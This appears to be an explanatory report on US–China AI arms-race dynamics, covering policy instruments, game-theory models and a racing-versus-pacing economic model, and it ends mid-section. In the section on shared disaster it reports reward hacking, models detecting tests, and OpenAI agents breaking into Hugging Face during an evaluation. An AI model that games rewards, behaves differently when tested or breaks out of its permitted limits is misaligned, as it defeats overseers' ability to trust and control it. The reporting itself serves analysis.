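# Policy instruments for governments facing arms-race dynamics in AI development

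## What is an AI race between governments?

An AI race between governments is a competition in which states try to lead in developing artificial intelligence, or at least not to fall behind, and each state's progress gives the others a reason to speed up. The United States and China are the two main competitors. Unlike an ordinary race, most past arms races had no finish line and went on for as long as each side kept responding to the other. This pattern is called "arms-race dynamics". It can develop whether or not there is a prize worth winning, and nobody yet knows whether there is one in AI. A government in this position can watch its rival, talk to it, invest in its own capacity, hold the rival back or slow its own developers.

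The usual explanation for arms races is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts states with householders, who can put bars on their windows without alarming their neighbours. Britain before the First World War needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. When Germany built a fleet, the British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring anyone closer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German fleet was an anti-British instrument, but argued that the British overlooked how vulnerable German colonies and trade were to the British navy in any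 dispute.

Two states that are both content with things as they are can still end up arming under this dilemma, because no higher authority can enforce their promises and no government can bind its successors. Analysts can make the dilemma worse by overlooking the option of mutual restraint. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author concluded that Britain should build after comparing what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both built, but he never considered the case in which neither did.

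Something similar happens in arguments about AI. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. His argument leaves out a joint pause, perhaps because he judged that Beijing would never agree to one. The same article quotes Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, the Centre for China and Globalisation, on why China is pushing ahead: "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance." Each man justified his own country's speed by pointing to the other country's, though only Bessent spoke for a government.

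### A race in weapons and a race in general AI

The phrase "AI arms race" covers two contests. One is over military technology such as drones, targeting software and systems that help commanders decide. Janes, a defence publisher, reported that China's five-year plan for 2026–30 prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI, autonomous systems and networked information. Armed forces order these systems and governments decide how to use them, so limits can take the form of rules about use. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. In the vaguer Chinese account, given in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control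 but did not mention military decisions.

The other contest is to develop general AI, meaning systems that can do most kinds of intellectual work. Companies build most frontier models (the most capable systems at a given time) and sell access to them. A model that writes software for a bank may also find security holes in a foreign power grid. The contest is harder to govern than a naval race, in which each government ordered its own battleships and could stop ordering them. Governments do not order most frontier models, so they have to encourage the companies, restrain them, or join in as customers and investors.

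Companies and governments can also want AI to develop at different speeds. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called on AI companies to slow frontier development in September 2026. Bessent ruled out a pause the same month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still reasoned in terms of a race, warning alongside his call that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger US national security.

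Some scholars reject the arms-race label altogether. Abiri (2025) lists several in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, including Paul Scharre, who wrote *Debunking the AI-Arms-Race Theory*, and adds that even the critics accept that the perception of competition shapes policy. That perception is enough for the dynamics described here, because a government that believes it is in a race will act accordingly, and its rival then has to deal with those actions.

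### How Washington and Beijing describe the contest

The US government openly describes AI development as a race. In July 2025 it published its main AI policy document, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, and the plan's official web page begins, "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". In the preamble, quoted by Computer Weekly, Trump called it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan relies on private companies to achieve this dominance. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), promises to free them from "bureaucratic red tape". It also commits the government to tighter chip export controls and to exporting American AI to allies.

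Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that each month gained does more for national security than oversight could by reducing risk. He points out that this belief suits companies as well as politicians, and quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". His description fits the plan's chapter on regulation better than the plan as a whole, which also recommends research into how to control AI systems and why they behave as they do.

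By late 2026 the United States was open to talks with China on AI. In September Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel for warning each other directly of dangerous AI events. On 10 November Bessent spoke of a dialogue on "superintelligence", the administration's preferred term for advanced AI, but insisted that the two countries would keep competing and should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Beijing objected, and three days later the two presidents met in Shenzhen, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

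Chinese diplomats reject the word "race". Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, asked about the global AI race in June 2026, replied that AI should not belong to major countries, still less be "dominated by contest and rivalry". In September her colleague Guo Jiakun responded to the American executives' call for a slowdown by criticising fear-mongering and "vicious competition".

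At home, China's leaders use more competitive language. Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, in April 2025 that China must make breakthroughs in basic theory and master high-end chips and foundational software to "win superiority in the field of AI" (translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). The five-year plan of March 2026 aims to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and China's state planners claimed in a separate report that the country already leads the world in AI research and application, GDN Online reported. The plan also includes a commitment to "extraordinary measures" to make China a global leader in AI and other technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026).

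Officials on both sides choose their rhetoric with an audience in mind. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* suggests that Bessent's starkest remark, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", was aimed partly at Americans who object to data centres near their homes. Mao and Guo were addressing foreign journalists. Plans that direct public money and effort are better evidence of intent, and they indicate that both governments are competing, though perhaps not for quite the same thing. China's plan gives top priority to "AI Plus", a programme that aims to integrate AI into 90 per cent of the economy by 2030, as The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reports. The American plan also calls for wide adoption, but it starts from the demand that the United States have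 the most powerful systems in the world.

### Two games

Two simple games from game theory help distinguish the possible situations. In both, two states each choose either to race (develop AI as fast as possible) or to hold back (develop it only as fast as safety work can keep up). A higher number means a state values that outcome more.

| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
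|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 1 |

The games differ only in the top two rows. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state most wants to race alone, whereas in the assurance game it most wants both sides to hold back, perhaps because it thinks haste is dangerous even for the winner.

The first model is the prisoner's dilemma. If its rival holds back, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraint. If its rival races, the state gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraint. Racing is better by 1 in either case, so a state does not need to guess what its rival will do. Both sides therefore race and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back. Trust does not help, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would still do better by racing.

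Repetition can change this. Suppose the two states face the same choice every year and each answers racing with racing. A state that breaks a period of mutual restraint then gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every year after that. Jervis therefore treats the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma much like the assurance game. The argument weakens if one burst of racing could bring a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large and lasting enough for one state to impose its will on all others. There might then be no later years in which to punish the state that broke the restraint.

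Jervis calls the assurance game the Stag Hunt, after a story of Rousseau's. Hunters who stay at their posts together will catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, and everyone has to judge whether the others will stay. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. The expected payoffs are then:

- holding back: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*
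- racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Holding back has the higher expected payoff when 1 + 3*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so when *p*, the chance that the rival holds back, is above one half. A state that puts this chance at 40 per cent expects 2.2 from holding back and 2.4 from racing, so it races. At 60 per cent the figures are 2.8 and 2.6, and it holds back. Small changes in belief can therefore reverse the decision, and a state that voices doubts about its rival gives the rival a reason to doubt it in turn.

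The threshold of one half depends on how bad it is to hold back alone, which Jervis regards as the strongest driver of the security dilemma. If that outcome is worth 1.5 instead of 1, a state needs to be only one-third sure that its rival will hold back. If it is worth 0, the state needs to be two-thirds sure. Jervis gives the example of the American dispute over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters argued that letting the Soviet Union get the bomb first made catastrophe "all but certain". Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter if China pulled away is closer to the supporters' view. Anyone who accepts it will want near certainty of Chinese restraint before agreeing to any American restraint.

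*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games are usually inadequate models of conflict between states, and that a security dilemma need not have the consequences usually ascribed to it. Applied to AI, the games leave out that companies are players too, that speed is a matter of degree, and that neither government knows its own payoffs, let alone the other's. The games are still useful for locating a disagreement. Two advisers who differ about a pause may disagree about which game the governments are in, or they may agree on the game and disagree about *p*.

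### The five instruments

Each of the instruments open to a government acts on a different part of this picture.

| Instrument | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Knowledge of what the rival has and is doing | The US plan to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects (AGORA) |
| Talks | Each side's expectations of the other | The US–China incident channel of September 2026 (The Straits Times) |
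| Public investment | One's own capacity | China's effort to master high-end chips and foundational software (CSET) |
| Controls on the rival | The rival's capacity | The US limits of November 2026 on remote access to advanced chips (Global Times) |
| Rules on one's own developers | One's own speed | President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded (AGORA) |

Monitoring and talks work mainly on *p*. In the assurance game they may be enough if they raise a government's estimate from 40 to 60 per cent. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma they achieve nothing unless they lead to an agreement with penalties, because restraint is never the better choice, whatever a government expects its rival to do. The other instruments affect capacity and speed, which brings back the security dilemma. A government may invest so that it can safely wait, but its rival sees new data centres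 and cannot tell caution from a bid for the lead. Export controls may slow the rival, but the rival also learns from them that the other side means to stay ahead. Rules on a government's own developers threaten the rival least but leave the government most exposed, because if it slows its own companies and the rival does not do the same, it ends up in the worst row of the payoff table.

### What smaller states can influence

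Most governments have no frontier developers to slow down and cannot make the United States or China slow theirs. They can still choose which AI systems to buy, what rules to set for their own markets and which international bodies to join. The few with companies that make advanced chips or chipmaking machines have more leverage, because export controls are easier to get around without their cooperation. The American plan therefore includes a programme to align allies' protection measures with US ones.

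The European Union's market is large enough for its rules to matter to foreign companies, but this leverage has limits. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if regulation there proved too heavy, according to a Reuters report that Abiri cites. The European Commission has also adopted some of the language of competition, declaring in April 2025 that it wants Europe to become a global leader in AI.

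The United States and China both want smaller states on their side. The American plan includes exporting AI to partners and countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, and China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In August 2026 a report circulated that the US government planned to write to countries that had signed its Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, telling them that they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives". The Chinese foreign ministry replied that all countries have the right to choose their partners, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). If the US enforces such a condition, signatories will be unable to belong to both camps and will lose one of the few ways a small state can keep its suppliers competing with each other.

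## What is at stake, and how uncertain is it?

The numbers in the two games stand for what a state gains by leading in AI, what it loses by trailing and what it risks by hurrying. No government knows the real values. To estimate them, it would have to answer four questions that well-informed people disagree about: whether a lead in AI turns into lasting power, whether a state can keep its lead, how likely haste is to cause a disaster that harms every side, and what capabilities and intentions the rival has.

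Much of the argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, but some of it already applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

### Does a lead turn into lasting power?

The case for a decisive advantage has several steps, which Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, trace through the writings of its supporters:

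1. AI systems become able to do most or all of the work of AI research, so progress no longer has to wait for human researchers.
2. The country that gets there first pulls away, because its better systems build still better ones.
3. It puts those systems to work on weapons and production, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, missile defences that blunt a nuclear strike, and factories that run themselves.
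4. It stops every other AI programme by force or threats, which makes its position permanent.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, found it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. But someone who gives each step in the argument a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should give the whole sequence only 24 per cent. The argument also assumes that the leader stays in control of its own AI. Even so, a 24 per cent chance that one state comes to rule the rest would be too high for any government to ignore.

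In a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon disputes the third step. He argues that AI could cancel nuclear deterrence only by making possible either a first strike that destroys all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a defence that stops nearly all of them. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers and buried stores at the same time, and nobody could rehearse it. As a rough illustration, if 1,000 separate things had to go right and each was 99.9 per cent reliable, the strike would have about a 37 per cent chance of success. Backup systems would raise that chance and decoys would lower it. Fearon doubts that the attacker could ever work out what it was. He is just as sceptical about a perfect missile defence, because a threatened country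 could smuggle bombs across the border or hide them offshore.

Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons would also deter invasion by a country that had grown immensely rich through AI. This is a strong argument against the idea that the United States or China could conquer the other. It does not apply to states without nuclear weapons, and Fearon accepts that early users of AI on the battlefield may be able to seize territory of marginal importance. A country that leads in AI might also gain great influence over trade and technology without invading anyone. Deterrence also does not remove the fear of being disarmed. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, warns that a state might attack because it believes its rival is close to being capable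 of a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible.

Economic history gives other reasons to doubt that being first matters so much. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told ECIPE (2025), a European think tank, that he began studying past industrial revolutions for lessons about AI and found that the evidence did not fit the standard theory, which centres on innovation in leading industries. In an interview with Wang (2025), *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, he said that the countries that achieved technological leadership had spread general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, across their whole economies, and had not necessarily monopolised the most advanced inventions. He stresses the education and training that made this spread possible. His cases come from Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan, according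 to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025).

China's AI Plus programme fits Ding's theory better than the American demand for the most powerful systems does. But ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* reports that Ding rates China's ability to spread new technology much lower than most accounts do. If he is right, the American lead in models may matter less than Washington thinks, and China may struggle to profit from AI even if it catches up.

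The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view of AI's effects in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting organisations to change how they work. They expect the economic effects to take decades, as they did with electricity, because organisations change slowly. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2023) had already described AI as an incremental step in the decades-long growth of the role of mathematics and data in modern life. It also observed that people usually had a central role in even the most striking examples of autonomy. That observation is dated now that AI agents do much of the programming in AI companies, but the point about slow adoption does not depend on it.

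The main weakness of the historical argument is that in all of Ding's cases, people had to learn the new technology and install it. AI that could do an engineer's work might relieve the shortage of skilled people that held countries back before. It would still face some of the same delays. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production methods and thousands of small decisions by people who want different things.

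### Can a state keep its lead?

AI models do not hold the lead for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for as long, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leader has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

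These figures describe competition between companies, so they don't show whether a country can keep a lead. Epoch AI also compared countries, using data that include OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. It found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, so all those changes at the top of the index moved the lead from one American model to another. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The index doesn't measure how many copies of a model a country has the chips to run, or what it does with them.

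The importance of a seven-month lead depends on whether AI speeds up AI research, the second step in the case for decisive advantage. If research continues at a steady pace, China reaches today's American level in seven months, and few forms of power are won or lost in that time. If research instead speeds up tenfold in any country whose systems reach a certain level, the United States gets there first and makes 70 months' worth of progress, nearly six years at the old pace, before China follows. China is still seven months behind, but the gap in ability is ten times as wide. If each new generation of systems speeds up research further, the gap keeps growing.

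*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts in which more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These are opinions, and nobody has observed such an acceleration. Computing power, energy and the time experiments take could hold it back, although supporters of the argument for rapid acceleration expect AI to ease some of these limits by designing better chips.

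Theft and imitation make a lead harder to keep. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, notes in the RAND collection that security experts think the leading companies are years away from being able to keep out skilled state hackers. He cites a reported breach at OpenAI in 2023 and the reported theft of trade secrets from Google in 2024. He concludes that other states will not be far behind, and that the main limit on them will be the computing power they have for adapting and running AI. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI strategy, argues in AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that even an advantage in chips may not last, because new methods keep reducing the computing power that AI needs. Stolen or copied models can keep a follower close but are less likely to put it in front. If the leader's systems improved every week, a model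 stolen a month earlier could be of little use.

### How likely is haste to cause a shared disaster?

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence. The country that starts it may be overtaken, the rivals may go to war, and people may lose control of the AI. The last danger arises because developers train these systems by rewarding results, and the reward is only a proxy for what they want. A system may find a way to earn the reward without doing what the developers intended. They can see what it does but mostly can't tell why. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that a system is safe, because frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of that incident as evidence that AI systems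 knowingly break rules in pursuit of rewards.

Competition leaves less time to solve such problems, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to work together on safety. Brundage thinks companies are already cutting corners. By 2025 they were giving outside testers between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that better procedures explain some of the difference. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their published safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did so.

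AI could cause a disaster without being superintelligent. Brundage describes a "flash war", in which two sides' automated systems respond to each other faster than people can intervene. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may judge the balance of power differently and both expect to win a war. Fearon is not very worried about conquest, but he worries that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological weapons, and a pandemic would spread beyond the country that had been careless.

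Sarah Kreps, another political scientist in the RAND collection, argues that developing AI slowly is also dangerous. She thinks states are most likely to blunder into war while they don't know each other's capabilities, as the United States and the Soviet Union nearly did several times between 1945 and 1962. Faster development would shorten that period, and general AI could then help governments foresee how a crisis might unfold. Her argument requires each side to see roughly how far the other has progressed, and the collection's editors question whether competitors would allow that.

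Aschenbrenner offers another argument for speed: a country well ahead can give up part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that the country may not choose to, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would.

For a government deciding how fast to develop AI, the risk added by haste matters more than the total risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent at racing speed and 2 per cent at a careful pace, slowing down removes most of the danger. If it is still 9 per cent at a careful pace, slowing down removes little of it, because most of the danger comes from the technology itself. Nobody has reliable estimates of the risk at either pace. In the 2023 survey, 40 per cent of researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but its emergence would not in itself be a catastrophe. A review by Rose Hadshar in the same year,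 quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large risk to humanity's survival or that it posed none. There is good evidence that companies cut corners under pressure, but the claim that this would end in catastrophe rests mostly on reasoning about systems that do not exist yet.

### What does the rival have, and what does it want?

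Public models give a fair idea of what China's companies can do, but a government also needs to know what its rival is keeping secret. Drexler points out that a government may not know what an adversary has developed alone, what it has stolen, what it knows about the government's own systems, or whether intelligence agencies are right about any of this. He cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023.

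Intentions are harder still to establish. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, disputes the claim that China is racing to superintelligence in pursuit of lasting dominance. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he calls that claim "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

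There is some support for this view. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports, which would be odd in a race. The 2024 call for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI also came from an American body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, technology companies began using the race with China to fend off regulation soon after 2017, when Beijing published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

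The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, interprets China's intentions differently. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), it points to Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, who has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Wu speaks for a company, so his plan does not show what the Communist Party wants. Xi's call to "win superiority" in AI and the "extraordinary measures" in the five-year plan are closer to evidence of state policy, though neither mentions superintelligence.

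Much of this disagreement comes from conflating two claims: that China is competing for leadership in AI, and that its government is trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate others. China is clearly competing for leadership, but the public evidence for the second claim is thin. China's aims could change quickly, though, possibly in response to American behaviour. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that foreign governments might be extremely concerned about how advanced AI would affect the balance of power. If China is content to spread existing AI through its economy, it might still start racing if it came to believe that the United States was about to gain a permanent lead.

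### How far apart are the forecasts?

Experts also disagree about when highly capable AI will arrive, partly because they are not all forecasting the same thing.

| Forecaster | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, quoted by Amadori and colleagues | AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | As soon as 2026 or 2027 |
| Brundage, 2025 | Computers that do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people | By the end of 2027 |
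| 2,778 AI experts in 2023, cited by Rendall and colleagues | AI that can outperform people at nearly all tasks | Even chance by 2047 |
| Kreps, 2025 | AI that reasons, learns and plans by itself across many fields | In 15 to 30 years, so 2040 to 2055 |

Brundage leaves robots out of his forecast, and the experts in the survey considered a wider range of tasks. That explains some of the gap between 2027 and 2047, but probably not all of it. Estimates have also changed, and Rendall and colleagues report that many experts now expect AGI within a decade and a few say it is already here. If those few are right, AGI has arrived without giving anyone a decisive advantage, so a government can learn little about the stakes from the date AGI arrives.

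### Three stakes cases

The possible answers to the first three questions combine into three broad cases.

| Case | What a lead brings | What haste risks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary technology | A modest advantage, which rivals can wear down | Accidents that existing institutions can handle |
| Lasting advantage | Great power, which the leader keeps | Less than a state would lose by trailing |
| Shared catastrophe | Little or nothing, because the winner suffers too | A disaster that harms every side |

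These cases are close to the three schools of thought that Amadori and colleagues identify, which predict, respectively, that AI will replace much human labour, let one actor dominate the others, or drive humanity to extinction. Two of the cases here are broader than the corresponding schools. Lasting advantage does not require the power to conquer a nuclear state, and shared catastrophe includes a pandemic or a war that many people would survive. The rival's capabilities and intentions affect how a government can respond, but not which case is true.

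The cases can also combine. AI might be an ordinary technology for ten years and then stop being one, or a country might win a lasting advantage after running a serious risk of catastrophe. Governments therefore have to decide how much weight to give each case. Ding's work supports giving more weight to ordinary technology, while Brundage's supports giving more to shared catastrophe. Aschenbrenner takes both lasting advantage and catastrophe seriously and concludes that the United States should race. The case also affects which game the race resembles, with lasting advantage closer to the prisoner's dilemma and shared catastrophe closer to the assurance game.

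### What could governments learn in time?

Governments can resolve some of these uncertainties through observation, early enough to be useful. Adoption is the easiest to track, because they can see from year to year whether companies are using AI and whether output is rising. Brundage's forecast will prove right or wrong by the end of 2027. Governments can also improve their estimates of a rival's capabilities, at least for large projects that need many chips and a lot of electricity. The rival's intentions are only partly visible, and a new leader or a frightening breakthrough could change them within weeks.

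Governments could also observe whether a lead compounds, but perhaps only shortly before it mattered. The warning sign would be a gap between American and Chinese models that widened as AI took over more of the research. If progress were ten times faster than it is now, a year's worth would take about five weeks, so a government that reviewed the evidence once a year would find out too late. Drexler goes further and argues that nobody can be confident that these uncertainties will resolve later, or that they won't.

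The two most important questions are whether AI could disarm a nuclear rival and whether people could control an AI system much more capable than themselves. Both may remain unanswered until the outcome is known. A state could learn for certain whether AI can disarm a rival only by trying it. Smaller failures such as the Hugging Face break-in show something about how AI systems behave when they escape their limits, but not whether people could control a much more capable one. Years without a disaster would not settle that either, and might lead to complacency. Rendall and colleagues compare such complacency to the way governments have come to treat nuclear deterrence, as though it will always work because it has worked so far.

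## When does racing pay, and when does restraint?

The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game are assumptions. Economists have also built models that derive the payoffs from how much a lead earns, how fast safety work advances, and how dangerous it is for AI development to get ahead of that work. A government can use such a model to estimate how large the danger must be before restraint is better than racing.

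In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia University, model when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. They suggest only in a footnote that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

### Outrunning safety

The model works as follows:

1. Two developers each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A developer's capability is the sum of its progress so far.
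2. Safety, meaning the state of safety research and of the institutions that deal with AI, advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is between 0 and 1. A racing developer therefore moves ahead relative to safety at speed 1 − *g*.
3. There is no danger while the more advanced developer stays level with safety or behind it. Once it has moved past, a disaster can strike at any moment and would end both developers' profits for good. The hazard is the rate at which disaster arrives.
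4. A developer's profit grows at rate *a* as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate *b* as its rival's capability rises. Because *a* is larger than *b*, both earn more when they advance together.

The hazard may grow as capability moves further past safety. Fudenberg and Koh therefore use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the safety line the same value as the changing hazard does.

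They compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both developers always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, when the developers are level with each other and with safety, they advance together at speed *g*. If one is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader chooses when to wait for it. A pattern is stable if neither developer could ever gain by departing from it alone.

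| Effective hazard | Stable patterns |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) | Racing only |
| Between (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) and (1 − *g*)*a* | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*a* | Pacing only |

The lower threshold comes from comparing joint racing with joint pacing. When both developers race, each advances faster by 1 − *g*. Each gains *a* from its own extra progress and loses *b* from its rival's, so profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*). If the hazard is smaller than this extra growth, both developers are better off racing, though people outside the two companies may not be. A developer can also secure at least the value of joint racing by racing alone, so no promise of restraint would hold.

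The upper threshold applies to a leader whose rival will race regardless. Slowing to the speed of safety reduces the leader's growth by (1 − *g*)*a* but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. Above the threshold, that delay is worth the lost growth. Only a leader can delay the hazard this way, because the danger depends on the most advanced system. A follower makes nobody safer by slowing down, and neither does one of two developers that are exactly level.

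Between the thresholds, each developer does best by matching the other, as in the assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard in this range. A leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then finds that the rival keeps racing, gets 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it had raced all along. This small loss is enough to make the leader race if it expects its rival to keep racing.

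If the model applied to states, restraint by the United States, which has the lead, would reduce the danger, but restraint by China alone would not. China would catch up while the United States waited, but that would be a normal part of pacing and wouldn't mean that pacing had failed.

### A worked example

Suppose that *a* is 2, *b* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, and that the hazard *h* is constant once capability has passed safety. Let the discount rate, which measures how quickly future profits lose value, be 3. The thresholds are then 0.5 and 1.0. Fudenberg and Koh do not work through this case, but their formulas give the value of each pattern for two developers that start level with safety:

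- joint pacing: 1 / (3 − 0.5 × 1) = 0.40
- joint racing: 1 / (3 − 1 + *h*) = 1 / (2 + *h*)

The model doesn't measure time in years, so for a rough sense of scale, let one unit be ten years. Pacing is then worth four years of profit at today's level. A hazard of 0.9 means a 59 per cent chance of disaster within ten years of passing safety, and a hazard of 0.3 means 26 per cent. The discount rate is 30 per cent a year, which is very high for a government.

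| Hazard | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | Stable patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.40 | Racing only |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.40 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.40 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.40 | Pacing only |

The values in the first row rule out the pacing pattern, but not every more complicated arrangement. Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing is the only possible outcome at a low hazard if the sum of the discount rate and the hazard exceeds a threshold. With these numbers the threshold is 5, and the sum in the first row is only 3.3.

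Developers in the model know the hazard, but governments do not. Suppose a government thinks the hazard is either 0.3 or 0.9 and cannot find out which. If *q* is the probability it gives to 0.9, joint racing has an expected value of 0.345*q* + 0.435(1 − *q*), which falls below 0.40 once *q* is above about 39 per cent. That threshold is an illustrative calculation for this example, not a finding of Fudenberg and Koh. A government that averaged the two hazards first would switch too early, at 33 per cent, because each further rise in the hazard does less damage than the one before.

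A government above the 39 per cent mark prefers joint pacing, but it will still race if it expects its rival to. Both hazards are below 1.0, so racing is the best reply to a racing rival in either case. Persuading a government that AI is dangerous therefore won't make it slow down unless it also believes its rival will slow down.

Faster safety work makes pacing easier to sustain, because developers that move only as fast as safety work then give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the thresholds fall to 0.25 and 0.5. At a hazard of 0.3, pacing then becomes possible, and at 0.9, racing is no longer stable. Patience also helps when the hazard grows with distance, because a patient developer gives more weight to the dangers late in a race.

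Delay makes pacing less attractive. In this model, capability that exceeds safety remains dangerous during a pause, so developers that have gone too far would face a long wait at risk. At a hazard of 0.9, the example's formulas give a limit of about 0.06 units of capability beyond safety. Two evenly matched developers would pass that limit after racing beyond the safety line for 0.12 units of time, or about 15 months on the ten-year scale. After that, even developers following the pacing pattern would keep racing.

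Whether such a limit exists depends on where the danger comes from. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes instead that only developing new technology is dangerous, so stopping removes all further risk and companies keep the profits from what they have built. That assumption fits a sudden loss of control during development, but not the risk that criminals misuse existing models or a foreign power steals them, which would continue during a pause.

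### How long can cheating go unnoticed?

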